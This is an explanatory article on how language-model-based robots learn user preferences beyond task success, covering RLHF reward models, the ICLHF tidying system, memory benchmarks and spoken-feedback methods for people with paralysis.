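# How robots that use language models learn human preferences, and why completing a task is not enough

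## What it means for a robot to meet human preferences

Preference learning in robotics is the study of how a robot can learn what people want from it beyond the goal of a task, and act on that. A preference may concern where the robot puts things, how fast it moves or how much care it takes. Much recent work uses language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Language models are suited to learning preferences because people mostly state their preferences in words, and because a model trained on text about kitchens already has some information about where forks are usually kept.

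Suppose someone tells a robot to set the table for dinner. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use the same chore to show how much a short instruction leaves out. They list the arrangement of the cutlery, the care it takes not to break a plate, the speed of the work and the comfort of people nearby, at whom the robot should not point a knife. The words "set the table" cover none of this. Anyone judging the robot's work has at least four separate questions to ask:

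- Did the robot put the plate on the table? This is task success: whether the robot reached the stated goal, however it got there.
- Did it put the plate where this user likes it? This is preference satisfaction: how far the behaviour met a given preference, scored separately from task success.
- Did it behave as the people nearby expected?
- Was the behaviour acceptable at all?

A robot can complete a task without meeting the user's preferences, or meet some of those preferences without completing the task. A robot that lays every fork on the right has set the table, but a user who wants forks on the left still has to move them. Another robot might lay the forks on the left and handle the plates gently, but run out of battery before setting the last place. A single score for both robots would hide that the first needs to learn a household habit and the second needs a bigger battery. Li,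 Jiao and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*. They write that "merely completing tasks is insufficient for cognitive robots", which should also learn what people prefer and apply it the next time.

Expectations need more care, because the vocabulary is loose. "Cognitive expectations" is not a settled technical term. Li and colleagues speak of "human expectations" in connection with a robot that tidies a table without regard to its user's preferences, so in their usage an expectation is close to a preference. Here the word has a different meaning: an expectation is what a person believes the robot will or should do, given what that person knows of its goal and abilities. The last part of the definition matters. The user who asked for the table to be set sees the robot take a knife out of a drawer and thinks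 nothing of it. A guest who walks in at that moment, and who knows nothing of the request, may be alarmed by exactly the same movement. People can also expect things they dislike. A user who has watched the robot take twenty minutes over four plates expects twenty minutes again, and would much prefer five. (Researchers have turned this idea into formal definitions, which come later.)

Acceptability works more like a limit than a preference. A user in a hurry might accept crooked forks if the robot works quickly, but speed does not make up for swinging a knife past a child's face, even if the child has stated no preference. This limit varies widely from person to person. A reporter who hired cleaning robots for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) kept them out of the bedroom and bathroom and did not want them in the laundry hamper. Before the robots arrived, the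 reporter also taped paper over photographs of the reporter, because remote operators would see everything through the cameras. The company behind the robots told the reporter that many people would never have a camera in the house, and that many others are happy to have their underwear folded.

### Planners and vision-language-action models

Whether a robot can take account of human preferences depends on how its software turns an instruction into movement. Two designs matter most.

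A language-model planner is a language model that writes the robot's sequence of steps and leaves the movements to other software. For the dinner table, the steps might be to open the cupboard, pick up a plate, put it on the table and put a fork to its left. Each step names an action that engineers have already built. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, as their planner. It also writes a rough map of the finished scene, showing which objects sit on, in or near others. Another program works out exact positions and angles from the map, and a motion planner then computes the arm's path.

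Planners are easy to correct. A user's preference can be added to the prompt as a line of text ("forks go on the left"), and the model can apply it in its next plan without any change to its weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning. However, a planner controls only what its steps can express. It can choose which side of the plate the fork goes on, but if the available steps have no setting for speed or for the direction a knife points while the robot carries it, adding a line to the prompt won't change either. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider only preferences about the outcome of planning.

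A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It is a kind of policy, a rule or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of the task. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes how a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times and a model learns from the result. Holson used to doubt that language models were much use to robots, because he thought planning was the easy part. Listing the steps for making tea is easy, but picking up the teapot and filling it is hard for a robot.

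A VLA does control how the teapot moves, because the network itself sets the speed and path, so it could in principle satisfy every preference in the dinner-table example. But it is harder to correct. Torne and colleagues point out that current VLAs cannot respond to spoken or written feedback in their prompts the way text models can. A user who says "more gently, please" may therefore see no change until someone fine-tunes the network by training it further on new examples. Some robots combine the designs, using a planner to choose the steps and a VLA to carry them out. In these robots, a preference has to reach the part that controls the relevant behaviour.

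As of late 2026, home robots can do a fair number of single chores, but not reliably, and often with a person at the controls. Tau Robotics in San Francisco rents out humanoid robots that vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Human operators steer them remotely, although a cofounder says the robot can already vacuum and mop without help. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that one reporter's first cleaning ended early after repeated stalls, and that in the second the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Shen and Du's *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (2026) reports that a robot named SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken and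 served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment in Wuhan. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of 15 household challenges that Holson set, including spreading peanut butter, far sooner than Holson had expected. Holson still thinks home robots are at least six years off, because a different table, different lighting or a different sock may make the same robot fail. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot system can yet reliably handle all of the laundry, from basket to ironing. Task success is therefore still far from settled, and researchers are working on it and on preferences at the same time.

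### How text models learn preferences

Most of the methods for robots borrow something from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. A text model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train another network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, called its reward, that tends to be higher for the answers people picked. During optimisation, the text model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the text model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People judge only a sample of the answers, and the reward model stands in for their judgement on the rest. The idea also applies beyond text, and Torne and colleagues trace it to work by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared short segments of behaviour.

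To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 0.5, a coin toss, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

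Training runs this calculation backwards, starting from the known choices to find the rewards that make them as probable as possible. The algorithm does this by minimising a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, a person who picks A adds a penalty of $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and the algorithm widens the gap between the rewards. A person who picks B adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the algorithm narrows the gap. If people choose A 73 times in 100, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays the same.

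The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, as do −5 and −6. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank behaviour, but it has no natural zero below which behaviour becomes unacceptable. If the robot waves a knife at a guest in both of the rollouts (complete attempts at a task, real or simulated) that a person is comparing, one will still be ranked above the other.

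Reducing each attempt to a single number also causes problems. If one robot sets the table faster and another sets it more carefully, it is unclear which of them a person should call better overall, and Torne and colleagues regard the resulting labels as ambiguous and noisy. Li and colleagues object that learning from comparisons takes so many of them that developers have to collect them from many people, and the reward model ends up with the preferences those people share. Shared preferences may be enough to teach a chatbot manners, but they do not show a robot on which side of the plate a particular user wants the fork.

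Optimisation is a further difficulty on a physical robot. A text model can turn out practice answers cheaply, whereas a robot has to carry out each rollout in real time, with real plates. Torne and colleagues judge proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that works well for language models and simulated robots, to need too many attempts for real-world robot learning. (Testing suffers from the same slowness, among other problems.)

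### The feedback a robot can receive

Chatbot users can do little except type, click or talk. People who share a room with a robot can also take hold of it, show it what to do, or tidy up after it. Each of these actions gives the robot different information.

- Comparisons. A person watches two rollouts and picks one. This is easy to do and fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly, but each answer carries very little information, and the robot has to set the table twice to get it.
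- Ratings. A person gives one attempt a score. Li and colleagues had participants rate a picture of the finished scene from 0 to 10 against a stated preference, as a way of testing their system. A picture of the finished scene is fine for checking where the forks are. It cannot show that the robot slammed the plates down.
- Demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, or performs it while sensors record the motion. The robot gets the whole movement, speed and path included. It also gets the demonstrator's own habits, and the demonstrator is often a paid operator, not the person who will eat at the table.
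- Physical corrections. The user takes hold of the arm and pushes it away from a guest. This is precise about the path and comes at the moment it matters. But the robot has to be safe to grab, and has to work out whether the push was about this guest, all guests or the wine glass next to them.
- Spoken remarks. "Forks on the left" takes a second to say and can cover every future dinner. Language models make this kind of feedback far more usable than it was, since they can turn the remark into a rule for the planner. Remarks are often vague, however, and "not like that" leaves nearly everything open.
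- Objects that people move afterwards. The robot finishes, the user shifts each fork to the other side of its plate, and the robot compares the table before and after. Li and colleagues count such adjustments as feedback, and note that people sometimes make them without thinking. The user has no extra work to do. The robot, on the other hand, has to guess at the reason: a glass may have moved because the user likes it on the right, or because somebody needed room for the salad.

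## A tidying robot that learns from instructions and rearranged objects

Tidying is convenient for studying preferences because anyone can inspect the resulting arrangement. Two people can agree that a table is tidy but disagree about where the things on it belong. Li and colleagues designed In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF) to handle such disagreements. The system turns what a user says and does into written preferences and adds them to the prompt of a language-model planner.

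The approach has a precedent in *TidyBot* (2023), in which Wu, Antonova and colleagues described a one-armed wheeled robot that picked objects up off the floor and put them away. The user typed in a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks going in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts going in the closet. A version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, condensed these into the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Given this rule and a list of new objects in a second prompt, the model assigned navy socks to the closet. The rule also made recognition easier, because the image classifier only had to tell light clothing from dark and did not need a category for navy socks.

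The model placed objects more accurately when it first wrote down a rule. With a rule, it chose the right place for 91.2% of the objects that were not among the examples, across 96 written scenarios. Accuracy was 78.5% when it went straight from the examples to the placements, and 45.6% when it had no examples and used only common sense. The physical robot put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. None of its errors came from the rules. The overhead camera missed 7.5% of the objects, the classifier mislabelled 4.5% of those the camera found, and the arm failed on 3.8%.

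Unlike TidyBot, ICLHF does not require the user to type out examples, and it gives the language model a report of what happened when the robot acted.

### Two loops around one planner

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback on an action is a number. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states (how the objects are arranged) and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions (such as "put on" or "open"), the reward is a function $R$ that returns a real number. Li and colleagues replace it with a function $R^*$ that returns text:

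$$R: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathbb{R} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad R^*: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathbb{F}^{\text{text}}.$$

A reward of −1 only marks a placement as bad, while a sentence can add that the box was closed or that the user dislikes stacks. The name ICLHF echoes RLHF, and GPT-3.5 Turbo takes the place of the policy that RLHF would train. But ICLHF involves no reward model or training, so a single remark can affect the very next plan.

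The first loop collects preferences. Some arrive as instructions, when a user objects to what the robot is doing. Others come from the user's own adjustments to the arrangement. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, call preferences explicit when users state them directly and implicit when the system has to infer them from behaviour. ICLHF stores both kinds in the same form, as sentences. (Adjustments are open only to users who can reach the table. Spoken feedback, which comes next, matters more to those who cannot.)

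The second loop collects physical failures. An action may fail, as when the robot tries to put something into a closed container, or it may succeed but cause a collision or a collapse. In simulation, the simulator reports these failures to the planner. On a real robot, a human observer reports them in speech or writing.

### One table, step by step

Suppose a table holds three books, two mugs, three pens and a closed pencil box, and the user asks the robot to tidy it. (The objects are invented, but ICLHF would go through these steps.)

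The planner first sorts the objects into groups, here books, mugs and stationery. It maps the finished table roughly using scene graphs, in which objects are points and relations such as "on" or "near" are lines between them. For $N$ groups it draws $N+1$ graphs, one for the layout within each group and one for the layout of the groups relative to each other, so this table needs four. It then places whole groups, with the mugs near the books and the stationery to the left. Finally, it arranges the objects within any group that has more than two, so it stacks the books and puts the pens in the box but leaves the two mugs as they are.

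At this stage the plan contains no coordinates. An optimiser called POG, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, supplies them. It works in the opposite direction from the planner, arranging the objects within each group first and then moving each group as a block. To save time it treats every object as the smallest box that would enclose it, and it searches for positions with a low total cost. Li and colleagues keep POG's penalties for instability and collisions and add two of their own:

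$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} = \sum_{l} \Big( \sum_{m,n \in l} \lVert m - n \rVert_1 + R(x^l)\, R(y^l) \Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sigma^2(\theta).$$

Here $l$ runs over the levels of the graph that hold more than one object, and $m$ and $n$ are the positions of objects on that level. The distance between them, $\lVert m - n \rVert_1$, is their separation along one axis plus their separation along the other. $R(x^l)$ and $R(y^l)$ are the width and depth of the patch of table the objects occupy. Suppose two mugs are 0.3 metres apart in one direction and 0.2 in the other. Counting the pair once, the distance is 0.5 and the patch's area is 0.06, for a cost of 0.56. If the optimiser slides one mug into line with the other, the distance falls to 0.3 and the area to zero, so the cost drops to 0.3. The second penalty is the variance of the objects' angles, $\theta$, which is zero when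 the objects are parallel.

These penalties make tables neat and compact. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic shared preference, but it is still a preference, and the penalties apply it to every user. If a couple keep their mugs at opposite ends of the table, where they sit, the penalties would count against that arrangement.

The planner could write the coordinates itself, as the language model does in LLM-GROP, an earlier method. When Li and colleagues had LLM-GROP lay out three to five objects on a dining table, it avoided collisions in 56.67% of attempts, compared with 100% for POG. This is a good argument for dividing the work, at least with a model of that generation.

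A motion planner now computes the arm's path and the robot starts work, but it can't put the pens in the box because the box is closed. ICLHF traces the failure to the relation "pens in box" and gives the task planner this failed relation, with the relations of the neighbouring objects as context. The task planner then writes a new plan for the whole table, in which the robot opens the box first.

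Later the user takes the books off the pile and lays them side by side. This changes two "on" relations to "near" relations. The language model compares the two arrangements and writes down a preference, perhaps that the user wants books laid side by side rather than stacked. The next time there are magazines on the table, the prompt includes that preference, so the planner lays them side by side as well.

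### Guessing the reason for a change

The user may only have wanted the book at the bottom. Li and colleagues don't describe a step where the robot asks the user, so a wrong guess stays in the notes until the user corrects a mistake it causes.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, had already worked on this problem for demonstrations. In their example, a user shows a robot how to throw away a can in two scenes. The instruction is the same both times, but the movements differ because the user likes to keep the can away from electronics, which they never mentioned. The method looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ by more than a set amount when the instruction doesn't explain the difference. It then describes both scenes to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, tells it that the behaviour changed, and asks for possible hidden preferences with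 a probability for each.

The robot asks the user a question when the entropy of those probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is above a chosen threshold. Entropy is low when one explanation stands out and high when several are about equally likely. If GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" 0.9 and two other explanations 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39. Three equally likely explanations give 1.10. For the pile of books, "dislikes stacks" and "wanted to read one" might be about equally likely, and a short question would settle it. But the probabilities also come from the language model, so if it gives a wrong explanation nearly all the probability, the robot will not ask.

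ICLHF also has the planner condense stored preferences into more general ones when they reach the maximum length the language model can take in. "Books flat", "magazines flat" and "plates side by side" might become "likes to see everything at once". A general preference saves space and covers objects the robot has never handled, but it may also cover too much. For example, the robot might spread plates along the shelf when the user likes them stacked in the cupboard.

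### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues built a benchmark from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of household activities based on surveys of what people need. It has 15 activities in 22 scenarios, with 1,596 objects, and covers tidying, cleaning, packing and loading. The researchers wrote a default preference for each type of task, such as laying everything flat on the table. Some preferences, like this one, make the work easier because flat objects do not topple, but others make it harder. For example, putting everything from a car into the same container leaves far fewer physically possible arrangements.

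The researchers compared planning with and without in-context learning only in simulated table tidying with 5 to 10 objects. For the condition without in-context learning, they removed only the parts of the prompt that dealt with learning preferences, so the comparison is between two prompts for the same planner, not between the planner and another method. They ran two sets of tests, one with everyday objects and one with plain boxes and cylinders.

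| Average score | Everyday objects, with | Everyday objects, without | Plain shapes, with | Plain shapes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the preference | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Applying the preference | 93.33 | 89.02 | 85.48 | 66.67 |
| Feasibility of the plan | 26.45 | 10.74 | 12.98 | 8.44 |

In-context learning improved every score in the table, but by widely varying amounts. For everyday objects, the application score rose by only about four points. Without in-context learning, the planner wrote down a preference that bore little resemblance to the actual one (0.39), but its arrangements still scored 89.02. The preference in that test was not to stack identical objects, which a planner could easily satisfy without having learned it. Li and colleagues noticed that language models already follow many common preferences, and chose more distinctive ones for later experiments.

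The plain shapes are a better test because they follow a rule that no household has, so common sense is of little help. The robot had to mix boxes with cylinders if either kind made up less than a third of the objects, and otherwise keep them apart. For example, it should mix two boxes with seven cylinders, but keep four boxes apart from five cylinders. In-context learning raised the score on this test by almost 19 points.

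The feasibility scores are harder to interpret because they combine whether a plan is logically sound with whether the robot could carry it out, and Li and colleagues do not state their scale. In-context learning multiplied the scores by about 2.5 for everyday objects and 1.5 for shapes. If the scores are percentages, most plans failed even in the best condition. Li and colleagues report that logical soundness fell sharply as they added objects, and that the planner often invented actions that did not exist, especially when it had to handle preferences without in-context learning. The application score is also unclear. It averages ratings and computed scores on scales of 0 to 10, but the results range from 66 to 93, and the paper does not explain the conversion.

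Li and colleagues ran the wider benchmark in another simulator, with 5 to 15 objects, and compared planning with physical feedback only, with preferences only, and with both. They found that physical feedback alone produced workable arrangements that ignored the preference, and that preferences alone could produce impractical ones. Only the combination produced workable arrangements that followed the preferences, including in a room where several applied at once. They also had a real Franka arm tidy a table, told it a preference, and then gave it a new table. They show photographs of the results but report no success rate.

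### Whether the user would be satisfied

Li and colleagues wrote the preferences used in these experiments. Participants, whose number the paper does not give, rated how well pictures of the resulting arrangements satisfied those preferences. Because nobody judged an arrangement against their own preferences, the ratings do not show whether a person living with that table would be pleased with it.

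TidyBot's evaluation had the same limit. Wu and colleagues recruited 40 people from their own institutions and showed them example placements along with the choices of two methods. Participants preferred TidyBot's choices 46.9% of the time and those of the strongest competing method 19.1% of the time, and otherwise found them equal. But the researchers asked which choices fitted the examples on the screen, so someone who would never sort clothes by colour could still answer correctly.

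A written preference also covers only part of what a user wants. A user who asks for everything to be laid flat may still be annoyed if the robot lays six magazines flat and leaves no room for a plate. A rater who knows only the written preference would give that table a high score.

To compute the learning score, a separate language model turns the learned sentence and the true one each into a list of numbers, $a$ and $b$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way. This detects shared topics well but is much less reliable on the word "not", because such models often place a sentence and its negation close together. A robot that learned "stack identical objects" could therefore score well when the true preference was "do not stack identical objects", and it would do the reverse of what the user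 wanted.

The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a language model given a clear written preference, or a rearrangement that reveals one, can write down a similar preference and plan accordingly, at least on small simulated tables. To find out whether users are satisfied, researchers would have to let people arrange their own tables, have the robot tidy them for a few weeks, and count how many things each person still moves afterwards.

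*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes a planner that weighs considerations such as convenience and appearance, using weights that come from participants rather than the researchers. *Pack It My Way* (2026) points out that most studies test whether a robot can learn from feedback, but do not isolate how the agent that relays the feedback affects what users say or whether they trust the result.

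### Remembering preferences over many sessions

A newer model would probably invent fewer actions than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than two years old when Li and colleagues published their paper in 2025. But tests suggest that remembering a preference and using it at the right moment is still difficult for newer models.

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced MEMENTO, a test in which a simulated robot does each task twice. The first time, the instruction includes everything the robot needs. The second time, the user asks for "my favorite mug" or a familiar routine, and the robot has to find the missing details in its record of earlier sessions. The simulation gives the robot perfect vision and movement, so a lower score on the second attempt mostly reflects how it uses its memory. With GPT-4o as the planner, the success rate was 95.0% with full instructions, 85.1% when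 the robot needed one memory and 63.9% when it needed two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well with full instructions, at 94.0%, but fell to 63.7% with one memory and 33.3% with two.

The planners did fairly well with single objects and badly with routines, which involve several objects and places. When they failed to use a memory, they often relied on common sense instead. One put toys on a table, although the record showed that this user wanted them on the bench. Adding more memories to the prompt made performance worse, even though the right one was always among them. This is a problem for any system that, like ICLHF, keeps adding preferences until the prompt is full.

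Scores are much lower when the robot also has to navigate by camera. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) tested whether simulated robots could walk to the object a user meant, given a history of earlier requests. With GPT-5, the robot reached the right object in 8.33% of cases without the history and 24.39% with a sample of raw records that included the relevant one. Organising the records into a structured memory barely changed the result (24.49%), but it raised success from 7.69% to 13.51% in cases where the user's habits had changed.

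Much of that failure has little to do with memory. In *PersONAL*, Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots a description of who owned what at the start of each task, then asked for an object such as Lily's backpack. The best system found the object in 28.9% of cases, while people steering through the same homes found it in 63.5%. Ownership is also factual and easier to state than a preference for uncluttered tables.

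Condensing old preferences, as ICLHF does, now looks riskier than it did in 2023. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with software agents in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own notes. Accuracy was 43.2% with the rewritten notes and 76.6% with the raw records. Each rewrite built on earlier ones, so small errors accumulated.

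*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar finding in simulated homes. One resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again, and with each illness things like drinking glasses move from the kitchen to the bedroom. The robot has to find objects without being told about the illness. In a month with one illness, a simple rule of looking wherever the object was last seen picked the right room first 82.1% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 language model, did so 77.0% of the time when it could read only its own nightly notes and 85.2% when it could read the raw sightings. Adding the notes to the sightings made no measurable improvement.

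The difference appeared again in a longer run in which the illness returned. On the first day of the first illness, the simple rule's accuracy on objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points. On the first day of the second, it fell by 31, because the old sightings were still stored. With notes alone, accuracy fell by 51 points the first time and 48 the second. The researchers found 426 notes that placed objects where they had gone during the illness, and none mentioned that anybody was sick. When they told the model the cause, it predicted the new locations well, but in seven of eight runs it later deleted the cause from its notes. The comparison of the two illnesses covers only three simulated households, and it measures where people leave things, not where they want them. Still, a robot would face the same difficulty with a user who wants the table clear on weekdays and covered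 in jigsaw pieces at weekends.

In TidyBot, a summary beat the raw examples by almost 13 points, which seems to conflict with the later systems' results. But TidyBot's model summarised a few consistent examples once, to handle new objects, while the later systems repeatedly rewrote their summaries as the facts changed and then used them to recall old objects. A sensible design would probably keep both a rule for objects the robot has never seen and the original records for checking and rebuilding that rule.

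A system that remembers a preference must also apply it in the right situations. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested software assistants on simulated users' preferences about interruptions and confirmations, over 99 sessions covering four months. Assistants with memory systems that searched for relevant entries did no better than assistants with no memory. Keeping the preferences in files improved accuracy, but the assistants then applied them in situations where they did not belong.

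The most encouraging result comes from *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a physical robot arm. The researchers told the robot about a user's food preferences in one conversation, restarted the program, and then asked only for a sandwich. All 24 steps the planner chose were consistent with the preferences, as were 20 of 24 after the user changed their mind in a later conversation. In another trial, the robot had a record of a carrot under a lid and a note that the user was vegetarian. It lifted the lid, found meat, corrected the record and declined to serve the meat. The sandwich scores measure only whether the planner chose the right steps, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) then carried out. Separate tests, described later, are needed to show whether a VLA itself follows preferences about how it moves.

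## Spoken feedback from people with paralysis

People with paralysis may not be able to rearrange objects for ICLHF to learn from, or push the robot's arm away when it comes too close. Many can still speak, but research on robot learning often treats remarks as an addition to physical feedback. *QuickLAP* (2025), for example, pairs remarks with physical corrections of the robot and leaves learning from language alone to future work.

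*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a system that needs only a user's remarks, which it turns into rules for three settings of an assistive robot: its speed, its distance from the user (the standoff distance) and how often it announces what it is doing. ICLHF, by contrast, dealt only with where things end up.

### Why comparisons are tiring

The usual alternative is to collect comparisons. With 18 configurations, meaning combinations of settings, the number of possible pairs is

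$$\frac{18 \times 17}{2} = 153.$$

Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues got through about 41 pairs in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, all 153 pairs would take almost two hours. Adding another setting with three levels would triple the number of configurations to 54 and raise the number of pairs to 1,431.

A researcher needs comparisons of every pair of options only if people's preferences might be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, because it gives each option a single score. Shankar and colleagues therefore used a method that treats each pair as a separate question. Their example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. These preferences are not circular,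 though, and the Bradley-Terry model could represent them by giving the fast, silent configuration a low score.

If a person's choices are consistent, a knockout tournament finds their favourite of 18 configurations in 17 comparisons, which would take about 12 minutes at the participants' pace. Other methods choose the most informative pairs as they go. Shankar and colleagues argue that even these methods are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they tested only exhaustive comparison, which accounts for some of the burden they measured.

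Language seems to have a smaller advantage over comparisons when people answer the same number of questions with each. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) describes a study in which 10 people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, answering 20 questions with typed remarks and 20 with comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time per question, partly because people had to watch only one movement. Nine people found remarks time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but eight found comparisons convenient and only six found remarks convenient.

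Remarks also carried more information. A person who says "farther from the stove" wants the robot to move farther from the stove than it just did. They also chose that remark over every other one they could have made, which suggests that distance mattered more to them than speed or height. The method trained its reward model on both conclusions.

### From "too close" to a rule

Suppose a user watches the robot bring a plate and says, "It came too close on my left, and that scared me." (This remark is invented but resembles one in the paper.) The system receives the remark along with the user's background (such as diagnosis and mobility aids), a list of the task's phases, and the allowed values of each setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then works through the phases one at a time, using its conclusions from earlier phases in later ones.

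It first sorts the facts into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, the standard vocabulary of the American Occupational Therapy Association (AOTA). Occupational therapists help people carry out everyday activities despite illness or disability. AOTA's *Domain and Process* lists five categories: occupations, contexts, performance patterns (such as habits and routines), performance skills and client factors. Client factors include strength and pain, as well as values (what clients think is important) and beliefs (what they think is true). A remark about feeling unsafe goes under values and beliefs.

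The categories are meant to keep the model from turning a complaint directly into a setting. One person may want more distance from the robot because their wheelchair needs room to turn, and another because a robot at the edge of their vision frightens them. The first needs the space however the robot behaves, but a warning might be enough for the second. Therapists use narrative reasoning to find out why something matters to a client, and the model has to infer this from a few transcribed sentences.

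Next, the model writes a default, any exceptions and a reason for each. For the invented remark, the standoff distance might be medium by default and high when the robot approaches the user's side, because the user felt unsafe there. The model then turns these statements into decision trees, one for each setting. The tree for distance would give "high" if the robot is approaching the user's side and "medium" otherwise. A conventional planner can read the tree and call the robot's existing functions, so the language model never controls the motors directly.

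Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the system runs the whole process 10 times. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then scores each set of trees. Shankar and colleagues chose a judge from another company because models may favour output from their own family. The judge checks that each question concerns a single observable condition, that its yes and no branches are distinct, and that every path ends in an allowed setting. Each tree gets 5 points per criterion for no violations, falling to 1 for four or more. With three trees and three criteria, the total is

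$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \sum_{c=1}^{3} \text{score}(\text{tree}_j, \text{criterion}_c) \leq 45.$$

The highest total wins. If no set gets full marks, the system stops and asks for human review.

The judge is prompted to ignore clinical logic, so a perfect score shows only that the trees are well formed. A tree that brought the robot closer whenever it approached the user's left could also earn the full 45 points.

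Shankar and colleagues say that translating remarks directly into trees caused severe logical errors in pilot tests, but they did not formally test the system without the clinical step. Some of the benefit may come from writing down an intermediate conclusion, clinical or not, since TidyBot also did better when its model first wrote a rule about laundry.

Like ICLHF, the system has no step for asking users what they meant. Asking would help, but answering adds to the user's workload. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, measured workload while people did distracting tasks, such as transcribing a video, and a simulated feeding robot kept asking them for help. The average workload score was 0.40 for 14 people with mobility limitations and three therapists simulating such limitations, and 0.36 for 89 people without limitations. The difference was statistically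 significant, though small compared with the variation within each group.

Their robot decides whether to ask by comparing the likely benefit with the predicted workload. It takes an optimistic estimate of the success rate for its second-best way of picking up a piece of food and subtracts a pessimistic estimate for its best. If the best has an estimated success rate of $0.7 \pm 0.2$ and the second-best $0.6 \pm 0.2$, the gap is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The robot asks when the gap is larger than the predicted workload multiplied by a chosen weight. In a study of 19 people, it succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. A robot could use the same calculation to decide whether to ask a follow-up question when someone says "too close".

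### Ten people and three ways of giving feedback

Shankar and colleagues recruited 10 adults, aged 45 on average, with paralysis affecting their arms and legs. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for movement and self-care, and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and social cognition. All could speak. They watched recordings of a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. The robot drove and made its announcements by itself, but a person controlled the arm. (Whether ratings of videos match ratings of live robots comes up later.)

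Each participant gave feedback in three ways, in varying order. In the questionnaire, they chose levels for the settings in seven situations. In the comparisons, they worked through pairs until they reached a 30-minute limit. For natural-language feedback, they watched the task in phases and said or typed any comments they wanted.

The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and natural language took 6 minutes 16 seconds, about 50% longer. Participants then rated the workload of each method on the NASA-TLX, a survey that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Natural language scored better than comparisons on all six measures. The results were closer between natural language and the questionnaire. Participants found natural language less demanding mentally and physically and thought they did better with it, but their average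 effort and frustration were slightly higher.

Shankar and colleagues attribute natural language's higher effort and frustration scores to one participant who was exhausted after doing the comparisons immediately beforehand. Without that person, natural language scored better on these measures too. The explanation is plausible, but with 10 participants, removing one after seeing the results can easily reverse a small difference. It is safer to call the two methods about equal on both measures.

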